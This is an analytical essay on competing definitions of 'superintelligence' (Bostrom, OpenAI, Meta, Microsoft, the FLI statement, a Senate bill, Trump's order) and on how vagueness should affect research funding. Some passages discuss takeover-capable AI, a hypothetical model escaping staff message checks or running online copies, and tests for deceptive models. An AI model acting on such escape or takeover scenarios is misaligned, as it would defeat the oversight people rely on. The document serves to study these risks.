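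They also disagreed about whether the term should describe the machine or its power relative to the world's defences. One critic pointed out that an AI doesn't have to be much smarter than people to overwhelm them if their precautions are poor. The writer considered this an advantage of the term, since it suggests both building weaker AI and strengthening the defences. The critic replied that researchers need to know which kind of machine they face. Some machines may be too capable to control, while others might be controllable but able to build an uncontrollable one if they got hold of enough computers.

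Another participant preferred "takeover-capable AI", and observed that some people have conquered much of the known world while being smarter than their neighbours in only a few ways. Someone else wanted a term for an AI that could become independent of humans, and pointed out that this ability depends heavily on the AI's surroundings. An AI with an internet connection could earn money and order circuit boards by post, while one limited to the technology of the 1800s might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer.

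The critic is right that the AI and the defences against it need separate descriptions, because a single term for both doesn't show which has changed. If banks and power companies fixed their software, an AI might stop being takeover-capable without being altered. Researchers studying how to control the AI would still have the same problem, while someone deciding whether to release it would need to know about both the AI and the defences.

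### When capabilities combine

Defenders of the broader concept answer that a list of separate capabilities may miss what happens when one system has several of them. Suppose a bank's security team tests a model for hacking and persuasion, and the model falls just short of dangerous in each. It might still empty an account by breaking into the email system, learning how the manager writes, and using that to persuade a clerk to transfer the money. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion outside that framework. A team that tested only for the capabilities the framework tracks could miss the persuasion part of such an attack.

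One capability can also speed up the development of others. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress so much that all the other threats on its list arrive very quickly. A researcher who studied each threat separately might miss this and plan for years between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and a test for success, from "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Getting a current model to follow instructions is a tame problem, but methods that work on one fixed model may not be enough for the wicked problem of steering a large population of AI systems while they rapidly redesign one another.

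A list can include combinations as well as single skills. Anthropic's sabotage threshold already combines heavy reliance on a model with its access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive people. But a list can include only the combinations someone has thought of. The word "superintelligence" is a useful reminder that a list may be incomplete, because it refers to a machine that would have nearly all the relevant abilities at once. It is much less useful for deciding which combination to test next, because researchers need the narrower terms to do that.

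### One system and three verdicts

A hypothetical model is far better than anyone at maths, coding, hacking and chip design, but no better than an average adult at persuasion and strategy. It could do all the work of its company's AI researchers at twice the cost of employing them. It runs in a guarded data centre, where staff check every message that leaves. The table applies three terms to this model, first as described and then with each of two changes made separately.

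| Term | In the guarded data centre | Thieves put a copy online | Running costs rise to ten times the researchers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold | Yes | Yes | Not by the cost test |
| Takeover-capable AI | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |

The model is a savant system, not a superintelligence, because persuasion and strategy are too important to count as minor exceptions. It crosses the research threshold because it costs less than five times as much as the people it could replace. If electricity became so expensive that the model cost ten times as much, it would fail this cost test with the same abilities, but it might still cross the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubled.

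Whether the AI is takeover-capable depends mostly on its surroundings. If it were kept offline in the data centre, it would have to get past the staff, and it is no better than average at persuading people. An online copy could break into other computers and run more copies of itself on them. Predicting how far it would get requires knowing how well other people have protected their computers and how quickly they would notice.

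Bostrom's term is the least useful of the three for this model. A manager who asked only whether the model was superintelligent would be told "no" and might relax, even though the research threshold calls for much tighter security. If a later version became far better than anyone at persuasion and strategy, the answer would be "yes", regardless of where it ran or what it cost, and the staff who check its messages could no longer assume that reading them was safe.

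## Do companies, campaigners and governments mean the same thing by the word?

Most of the definitions so far come from people who study superintelligence. Since 2025 the word has also appeared in product announcements, a petition, a US Senate bill and a presidential order, and few of these documents follow Bostrom's definition.

### The companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes ways for governments to prepare for superintelligence. According to The Decoder, the company defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Chalmers fixed his baseline at current human standards, but OpenAI's rises whenever AI assistants improve, and the definition doesn't specify which assistant people may use. If it is the superintelligence itself, they can copy its answers, and it will outperform them only when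 they wrongly overrule it. If it is last year's model, the standard is much easier to meet. The definition also doesn't specify how far ahead the AI must be, or at which tasks.

Two news articles about the same paper then changed whom superintelligence is compared with. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, left out that the humans would have help from AI, while *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* raised the standard to outperforming "the collective brilliance of humanity".

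In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals and become better friends, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He set no standard for what counts as superintelligence. "Personal" refers to who directs the machine. Zuckerberg contrasted his plan with those of rivals who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on handouts.

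Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses the word differently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang's warning that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Zuckerberg wants to offer the public superintelligence through glasses, so he presumably doesn't mean a machine that humanity can't control. Wang's figure also can't be checked, because there is no unit for measuring it.

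Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, used "superintelligence" in two senses in one essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). The first is AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and he wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how to keep it safe. The second is the "humanist superintelligence" that Microsoft is building, which has limited autonomy and tends to specialise in one domain. He expects a "medical superintelligence" within a few years, with "expert level performance" at diagnosis. Expert level means no better than the best humans, but his evidence suggests more than that. A Microsoft system solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic puzzles, and he put the limit for human doctors at about 20%. Bostrom had a separate label for superhuman ability in one field and didn't count it as superintelligence.

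On Microsoft's website, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to remain controllable and in the service of humanity. The essay goes further and describes AI that "always" works for people. If "always" is part of the definition, a machine that escaped control would never have been a humanist superintelligence, but defining the term this way doesn't make the machine Microsoft builds any easier to control.

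Some business leaders are also using the word in place of "AI", as Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did on earnings calls in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*.

### The petition and the bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to a note above the statement, a superintelligence would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's wording, although "all humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together.

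The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a weaker definition, in which the machine need only outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Some signatories it quotes meant other things by the word. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", which is the opposite of Suleyman's definition. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that when technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements.

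Signatories also disagree about what they asked for. Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures first. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the same text an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

A month before the statement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that does define the term, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). An "artificial superintelligence" must have three characteristics, or people must be able to modify it easily so that it has them:

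- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The second condition describes something closer to AGI, because a system can meet it by matching humans. The third condition has so many qualifications that it is hard to say which systems would fail to meet it. The U.S. Senate bill had not become law by February 2026.

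### President Trump's "super intelligence"

On 19 September 2026 Donald Trump complained on social media that the term "Artificial Intelligence" was inaccurate and inelegant, and asked his followers to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that "Superior" came first, with about 41% of the votes on both Truth Social and X. Three days later, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now use "super intelligence", which had not been an option. He called it "much more accurate" and hoped the rest of the world would adopt it.

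On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Giella reports that it directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The order justifies the change by what today's most advanced systems can do, but its definition covers everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. Under this definition, even an email spam filter counts as super intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

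Trump called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to continue using the term. Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models that have reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with the change, but inconsistently. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but that half of the 12 listed projects still had "AI" in their descriptions.

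Tech Times UK objected that the term already meant a hypothetical machine that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The article cites Axios, which found it unclear whether Trump had intended any reference to that meaning. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Nobody will read him that way, but an agency that wants to fund research on controlling machines far more capable than people now needs another name for them, or must rely on readers to notice the missing space.

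### Which definitions would today's models meet?

The last column of the table gives a verdict on the best models available to the public in late 2026.

| Definition | Comparison class | Margin | Range of domains | Do the best public models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | None | None | Whatever the user wants to do | Impossible to tell |
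| Meta (Wang) | Humans | "1000x" | Every field | No |
| Microsoft, superintelligence in general | Humans | "Far beyond" | All tasks | No |
| Microsoft, humanist superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Usually one domain | Probably not, because they are too general |
| Future of Life Institute, statement | All humans | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Future of Life Institute, press release | All humans | None | Most cognitive tasks | Probably not |
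| Senate bill | Humans | None, since matching them is enough | Most domains or tasks | Arguably |
| Trump's order | None | None | Any prediction, recommendation or decision | Yes |

The models don't meet Wang's definition, Suleyman's general one or the statement's, because each requires a lead in all or nearly all domains and the models' judgement is far behind their maths and coding.

OpenAI's definition doesn't list any domains, so someone could argue that a model already meets it in mathematics. Applied to a whole system, though, the definition sets a standard above AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an August 2026 interview quoted by Lockwood that the company was "not quite yet" at AGI.

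We can't tell from Zuckerberg's letter whether any current model counts as superintelligence. One could qualify if the only test were the purpose he describes, helping people pursue their goals, because assistants already do that. But he described superintelligence as "in sight", which implies that it hadn't arrived.

Suleyman would not call a general-purpose model that writes software, drafts contracts and browses the web on its own "humanist", however capable it is, because it has too many abilities. The other definitions exclude the same model because it can't do enough.

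Whether a model meets the press release's standard of "most cognitive tasks" depends on who writes the list of tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks were in maths and coding, a model that beat everyone at those would pass. The same model would probably fail if the list were closer to what people do all day.

The Senate's definition is the hardest to apply. It doesn't specify which humans a system must match. The best models may well match a typical adult in most cognitive domains, and they already complete long software tasks alone. Whether they could "plausibly" escape control by modifying themselves is a matter of opinion. A company's lawyers and the government's could reasonably disagree about whether a model qualifies, which is a serious fault in a legal definition.

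### Specialists disagree too

Politicians and marketing departments use the word loosely, and so do some people who debate AI online. In a LessWrong discussion about whether Dario Amodei believes in superintelligence, participants disagreed about whether his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be one. One reader thought it obviously would. The writer who started the discussion replied that it wouldn't, conceded that the post's definition didn't rule it out, and declined to define the term further that night. The writer seems to have had in mind something that would soon produce advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, which are structures that capture most of a star's energy.

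Another reader looked the word up and found that Wiktionary defined it as intelligence above the level of a human genius, while the Oxford English Dictionary gave three meanings, none of them quite the relevant one. Bostrom's book supports the first reader. It counts an imaginary planet with only 700,000 geniuses as a collective superintelligence, and Amodei has spoken of 100 million geniuses.

One participant recalled an Anthropic employee agreeing that building something massively superhuman would be extremely dangerous, and concluding that nobody should do it. Under the writer's definition, Anthropic could follow that advice and still build Amodei's "country of geniuses", but under the first reader's it could not. Another participant suggested that every head of an AI company distinguishes systems worth planning for from idle speculation, but that each draws the line at a different level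 of ability.

### Whose interests does the idea serve?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that people who predict superintelligence are mainly pursuing "a strategy for power", and that warning about machines is secondary. He lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork.

He points out that many of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. Their warnings make them look like indispensable guardians who need enormous investment and very little regulation. Since the middle of the last century, forecasters have repeatedly said that human-level AI is five to 20 years away. He thinks this interval is convenient because it justifies spending now while putting off accountability. Meanwhile, warehouse workers follow routes set by software that also monitors their bathroom breaks, and moderators suffer trauma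 from viewing the worst material on the internet.

O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that investors' interests prevail when they conflict with talk of saving humanity.

None of this shows that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. A company can profit from warnings about a risk whether or not the risk is real. O'Sullivan mostly accepts this. He credits Bostrom with a rigorous framework, admits that early theorists clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and writes that his political proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. His main complaint is about how the idea is used in politics and business.

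Interests affect how far to trust someone's word. When OpenAI states that the transition to superintelligence has begun, people who can't inspect its unreleased models should allow for what the company gains from being believed. They needn't do this for a mathematical proof that anyone can check. The signatories of the 2025 statement also have an interest, since they want to stop the companies, and investors who would lose money from a halt have a reason to call the danger imaginary.

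O'Sullivan himself uses the word loosely, treating AGI and superintelligence as one idea and adding self-improvement and possible hostility to it. But his argument helps explain why companies might prefer the word to stay vague. Meta can attract investors with the machine Wang describes and customers with the one Zuckerberg describes, as long as nobody asks which one it is building.

### Was the statement too vague to act on?

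Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, records the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball complained less about the definition than about how the ban would be enforced. He said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it worldwide would take an organisation with almost unlimited power. He would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "never", but he was worried by the condition that someone must first show superintelligence to be safe, because he couldn't see how researchers could do the work needed to show this under the ban.

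The signatories answered that the statement was not meant as a draft law. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people who discover that many others share their concern can then work out a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that much work remained. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, compared the case to child labour, which he said people were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

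Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. He is right, though restricting it was still difficult. In 1833 the British Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. England had no national register of births until 1837, so surgeons had to judge from a child's strength and appearance whether the child was old enough. The age limit was exact but hard to check, though inspectors could at least see the child. A ban on developing superintelligence has to prevent a machine from being built, so somebody must judge in advance which projects might produce one.

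Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any action with a "substantial chance" of directly creating superintelligence. This is sensible, but it replaces a vague level of ability with a vague probability. The conditions for lifting the ban are vague too. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever had both scientific consensus and public support in advance. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans want superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement doesn't specify what percentage of the public would have to favour building it for there to be "strong public buy-in", or who would decide whether scientists agree.

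The statement is clear enough for a petition, because a reader can oppose building such a machine without knowing exactly which systems would qualify. Ball's criticism is fair if the statement is read as a policy. The disagreement between Russell and the *Asia Times* writer suggests that the coalition would lose some members as soon as a government tried to put the statement into practice.

### What a pledge or a law needs

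A company's pledge not to build superintelligence needs a stricter definition than a petition does, because the company that has to keep the promise also interprets it. Microsoft could promise not to build "superintelligence" and keep building "medical superintelligence" without breaking its word. A useful pledge would name the abilities that count and the tests for them, and give someone outside the company the final decision on whether a system qualifies. The company would have to agree to these terms before it has a product it wants to sell.

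A law has to work even for people who want to evade it, so the Senate bill bases developers' duties on the amount of computation used in training rather than on the word "superintelligence". Developers must submit a system for government testing if they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and those who refuse face fines of at least $1 million a day. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The bill uses the vague term only in questions for the testing programme to study, such as whether existing systems could become superintelligent and whether the government should then nationalise them.

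The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. If developers made training nine times more efficient in a year, they could produce an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would no longer cover it. One proposal for an international agreement led by the United States and China would likewise limit the scale of training and track chips, and would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors could count chips, but to enforce the research ban they would have to decide which papers bring superintelligence closer.

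Another approach is to avoid a general term. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms mislead lawmakers, and compares AI to privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats as a cluster of separate protections with no single definition. A legislature could write one rule for systems that help people make weapons and another for systems that run without supervision, much as companies already set separate thresholds for different capabilities.

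Researchers have more freedom to choose and change their definitions. Two groups can study superintelligence under different definitions, as long as each states its own. A poor choice confuses some readers and perhaps wastes a year of work, but researchers can change the definition in their next paper. Under the Senate bill, by contrast, an energy secretary who found that 10²⁶ operations had become the wrong threshold could only propose a new one, which Congress would have to approve by joint resolution.

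## How much should vagueness lower the priority of the subject?

People who fund research on superintelligence have to decide how much money the subject deserves before anyone agrees on a definition. Vagueness could count against it in four ways:

- It widens the range of estimates of how much harm is at stake.
- It lowers the chance that work done today will apply to whatever machine arrives.
- It makes progress hard to judge, so funders may keep paying for work that is failing.
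- It leaves room for arguments in which a minute chance of a vast disaster outweighs everything else.

Nobody knows the numbers that would settle how much each of these matters, but invented ones can show which disagreements are worth having.

### A worked example

Imagine a foundation whose applicants use "superintelligence" in three senses. Some mean a machine that beats the best individual human, some mean one that beats all of humanity working together, and some mean one that could overwhelm every defence people put up. Assume for simplicity that the senses are nested, so that any machine that overwhelms all defences also beats humanity, and any machine that beats humanity also beats the best individual. The foundation makes these guesses:

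| Reading | Chance that such a machine arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the best individual | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| Beats humanity combined | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Overwhelms all defences | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

A more capable machine is less likely to arrive but more dangerous if it does, so the two columns partly cancel out, and the largest product is only 1.8 times the smallest. The readings also overlap, because a catastrophe caused by a machine that overwhelms all defences counts under every reading. Such catastrophes make up more than half of the 0.036.

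The foundation must also guess how likely it is that research done now would apply to a superintelligent machine when one is built. The research is worth 100 times as much if that chance is 0.5 as it is if the chance is 0.005. On these figures, time is much better spent debating whether present methods will carry over than choosing a definition.

Other guesses give a different answer. Suppose the foundation thinks a machine that overwhelms all defences has only a 0.001 chance of arriving, and changes nothing else. The product for that reading falls to 0.0002, while the overall danger is still 0.036, which is 180 times as large. Nearly all the danger now comes from machines that fall short of the extreme reading. A foundation that had defined superintelligence in the extreme sense would rank the subject low and overlook almost all of the danger.

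### Uncertain figures and low figures

Forecasts about advanced AI vary with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

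Neither question was especially vague, so a sharper definition of superintelligence might not make forecasts much more consistent. The forecasts may have differed partly because the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

A wide range of estimates doesn't by itself lower the average. If the foundation can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.036 or 0.0002, and thinks the two equally likely, it should use about 0.018, which is half the higher figure. Similarly, if it can't tell whether present work has a 0.5 or a 0.005 chance of applying, the average is about 0.25. Vagueness would lower the priority a hundredfold only if it were a reason to believe the low figure.

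Vagueness is sometimes a reason to lower the subject's priority, because a team that can't say what kind of machine it is preparing for will probably prepare for the wrong one. But most of the doubt about whether current research will apply to superintelligence comes from not knowing how the machine will work, and a better definition wouldn't resolve that. A committee could define superintelligence as beating every human at 990 tasks on a list of 1,000, and engineers would still not know whether the machine would learn from text, from rewards or in some way nobody has tried yet.

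The choice of reading can also matter here. Methods tested on today's models might have a 0.5 chance of working on a machine that beats the best individual, but only a 0.05 chance of working on one that overwhelms all defences. Multiplying these chances by the products in the table gives 0.018 and 0.001, so the first result is 18 times the second.

### Paying for work that nobody can grade

Suppose the foundation has $20 million and ten teams, only one of which has an approach that will work. If the foundation can recognise progress, it can give each team $1 million for a year and then give the remaining $10 million to the team that is succeeding, which gets $11 million in total. If it can't, it has to spread the money evenly, and that team gets $2 million. Being able to judge progress therefore lets the foundation give the successful team five and a half times as much money from the same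 budget.

This is a serious problem, and it probably accounts for most of the harm vagueness causes. Even without defining superintelligence, the foundation can reduce it by asking every team to say beforehand what result would count as failure. For example, a team that claims it can catch deceptive models can agree to try its method on models that other people have secretly trained to deceive. Some theoretical work offers no such test, so the foundation has to rely on the opinion of other theorists.

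### Tiny chances of vast harm

Some arguments for working on extinction risks count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering its probability by one in a trillion is worth as much, on average, as saving 10,000 people for certain. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, and the vaguer the danger, the harder it is to show that the true figure is lower than claimed. The same reasoning would favour any project whose backers claimed a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, even if two such projects had opposite aims.

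Most people who worry about superintelligence think the probability is large, so they don't argue this way. Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

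Those figures are rough. The median answer to most versions of the question was 5%. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median was the same among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. AI Impacts uses this to show that worried researchers didn't distort the result by being keener to answer. The finding also suggests that many respondents answered without much thought.

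Leaving out future generations is one way to check whether an argument depends on tiny probabilities of vast harm. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and a $100 million research programme would remove 1% of the danger if its work applied. The table gives the average cost per life saved.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the work has a 0.5 chance of applying | If it has a 0.005 chance |
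|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | $69 | $6,900 |
| 0.0002 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |

The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and only the first figure in the table is clearly lower. But American regulators often accept safety rules costing around $10 million per life saved, and by that standard even $1.25 million is cheap. The 1% is a guess like the others, and the costs are inversely proportional to it. If the programme removed only a ten-thousandth of the danger, every figure would be 100 times higher.

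### Sotos's case for putting other risks first

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) accepts Bostrom's definition but still ranks the subject low. He argues that a mind can do harm only through the tools it is connected to. Stalin's brain, for example, could not have killed a million people in two years if it had been in Switzerland. The most dangerous tools already exist, and people can use them with the help of specialised software, so Sotos thinks a superintelligence would just be one more agent able to end civilisation. He considers biotechnology the most urgent danger because so many people might learn to misuse it.

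He then estimates how much the newcomer would add. If N people can each end civilisation, act independently and have the same small chance P of doing so in any year, the median time that civilisation survives is:

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)), or roughly 0.69 / (N × P) years

With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. Adding one more person, or a machine no more dangerous than a person, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and the same addition shortens it by less than seven hours.

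The result is so small because Sotos starts by assuming that the machine is no more dangerous than one person. He also considers a murderous machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is equivalent to 50,000 more people. Adding it to the original 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 such people are likelier, and likely to come sooner, than a machine that wants to kill everyone. That forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

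Sotos also argues that if people alone had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, no machine could add more than 1 percentage point to the risk. But his 3,000 people have only about a 6% chance of doing so in that time, and it would take about 230,000 of them to reach 99%. He discusses a group nearly that large, the 180,000 scientists who wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since 2015, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Its survival is weak evidence that people are less dangerous than that, which would mean a machine could add more to the risk.

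The assumption of independence is doubtful too. A superintelligence could teach thousands of people to do what only experts can do now, or help governments stop them, so its arrival would change the other numbers.

The formula gives a reason to worry about the machine first. If better security reduced the 3,000 dangerous people to 300, the median would rise from 231 years to 2,310 without the murderous machine, but by only about eight months with it, because the machine accounts for nearly all the danger.

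Sotos has a better argument, which doesn't need the formula. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for physical supplies, so safeguards on dangerous tools might stop it as well as people. That is a good reason to fund the safeguards, but not to neglect research on the machine.

### Brundage's case against ignoring the subject

Bostrom used "null hypothesis" for the view that people need not take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Brundage (2015) wrote in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that Bostrom had demolished this view. Highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but making them safe looked hard enough to justify serious research immediately.

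Brundage did not think Bostrom had shown what would happen. He reported the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI would hit a wall of complexity, which might also explain why whales aren't superintelligent despite their large brains. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. Brundage thought settling these disputes would take a rigorous account of intelligence, and that the field didn't have one.

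He therefore accepted that the concept was unclear and still wanted research on it. These positions are consistent because he argued only that the right amount of research was more than none. He doubted whether preparing for superintelligence was the "essential task of our age", as Bostrom had called it. A foundation that agreed with everything in the review would know to fund some of this work, but not whether to give it 1% of the budget or half.

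### What AI researchers think

In 2016 most AI researchers agreed there was a problem but thought it could wait. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 AI researchers, who read Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. Yet 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems. These answers are consistent if researchers believed early work wouldn't apply to the machines eventually built, which was the guess that mattered most in the worked example.

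In the same survey, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. A later survey, described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68% in favour, and DailyAI gives about 70% for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the most recent survey, from last month, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

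Opinion has clearly moved, but it is harder to say towards what. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described AI safety to its respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone concerned only about a bank's chatbot inventing interest rates could agree that such work deserves more priority. Researchers might also want to slow AI down because of job losses or fraud.

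UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worries them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. This doesn't contradict the other results, which came from a different kind of question. A person whose main worry is misinformation can still give extinction a 5% chance and want someone to work on it. About 4% of the people UCL approached replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, so neither group necessarily represents the whole field.

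### Clarify first, or spend the money elsewhere?

Defenders can argue that vagueness is a reason to raise the subject's priority. If something might matter enormously and nobody can say exactly what it is, finding out should come first, and doing so is cheap because it mostly takes salaries and time.

Research has clarified a closely related word at least once. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes a project that began in 2009, when it was unclear what critics of a coming "technological singularity" were attacking. The organisers commissioned essays from both sides and printed a short rebuttal after each. They found that people were using "singularity" for two different events, one in which machines become superintelligent and may threaten everyone, and one in which people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. Newspapers and respected magazines had been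 confusing the two. The project left open whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

We can use the earlier figures to estimate the value of clarification. Suppose the foundation puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.036 and thinks present work is equally likely to have a 0.5 or a 0.005 chance of applying. Its $100 million programme would save 1.44 million lives on average in the first case and 14,400 in the second. A malaria charity would save 20,000 with the same money. Without further information, the foundation should back the programme. If it learned that 0.005 was right, it could switch to malaria and save 5,600 more people. There is an even chance of that, so learning which figure is right would save 2,800 more lives on average. If finding out took an extra $1 million, that money would otherwise save only 200 people through the charity.

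That calculation assumes the clarifying work succeeds. If the work had only a one-in-twenty chance of producing an answer, it would be worth 140 lives, and the charity would be the better choice. A chance that low is plausible, given how hard outsiders have found it to tell whether deconfusion research is making progress.

Critics can also reply that other projects don't need clarifying. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts chose the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Specialists then defined each problem, proposed projects and described what success would look like. A foundation could fund these projects now and know within a few years whether the money was well spent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also calls for closer scrutiny of what is given up to pursue particular approaches to alignment.

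Vagueness is a strong reason not to spend large sums on the subject. It is a weaker reason to refuse a small budget for clarifying it, because a few philosophers and computer scientists cost very little compared with securing a data centre. A project can also be precisely specified and still have little value, such as repainting the data centre.

### Work that is useful on every reading

Some work would be worth funding whichever kind of machine arrived, and even if none did, an outcome given a probability of 0.4 in the worked example. Safeguards on dangerous tools are the clearest example. Hospitals that can contain an epidemic and power companies that fix their software protect people from criminals and accidents now, and would make it harder for a machine to do harm later. They also lower the chance that a machine able to overwhelm all defences ever arrives, since whether a machine can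 do so depends partly on how strong the defences are.

Protecting AI models from theft is similar. Once thieves copy a model, its developer can't monitor the copy, limit what it does or switch it off. That is already bad if the model is good at fraud, and much worse if it outperforms everyone.

One of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is "scalable oversight", or supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects this problem to Bostrom's worry about how anyone could supervise a superintelligence. Developers already need scalable oversight because models produce code faster than people can read it. Researchers can test a method today by having non-experts use it to supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The method might still fail on a machine far more capable than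 the experts, but it could help developers notice trouble while building one.

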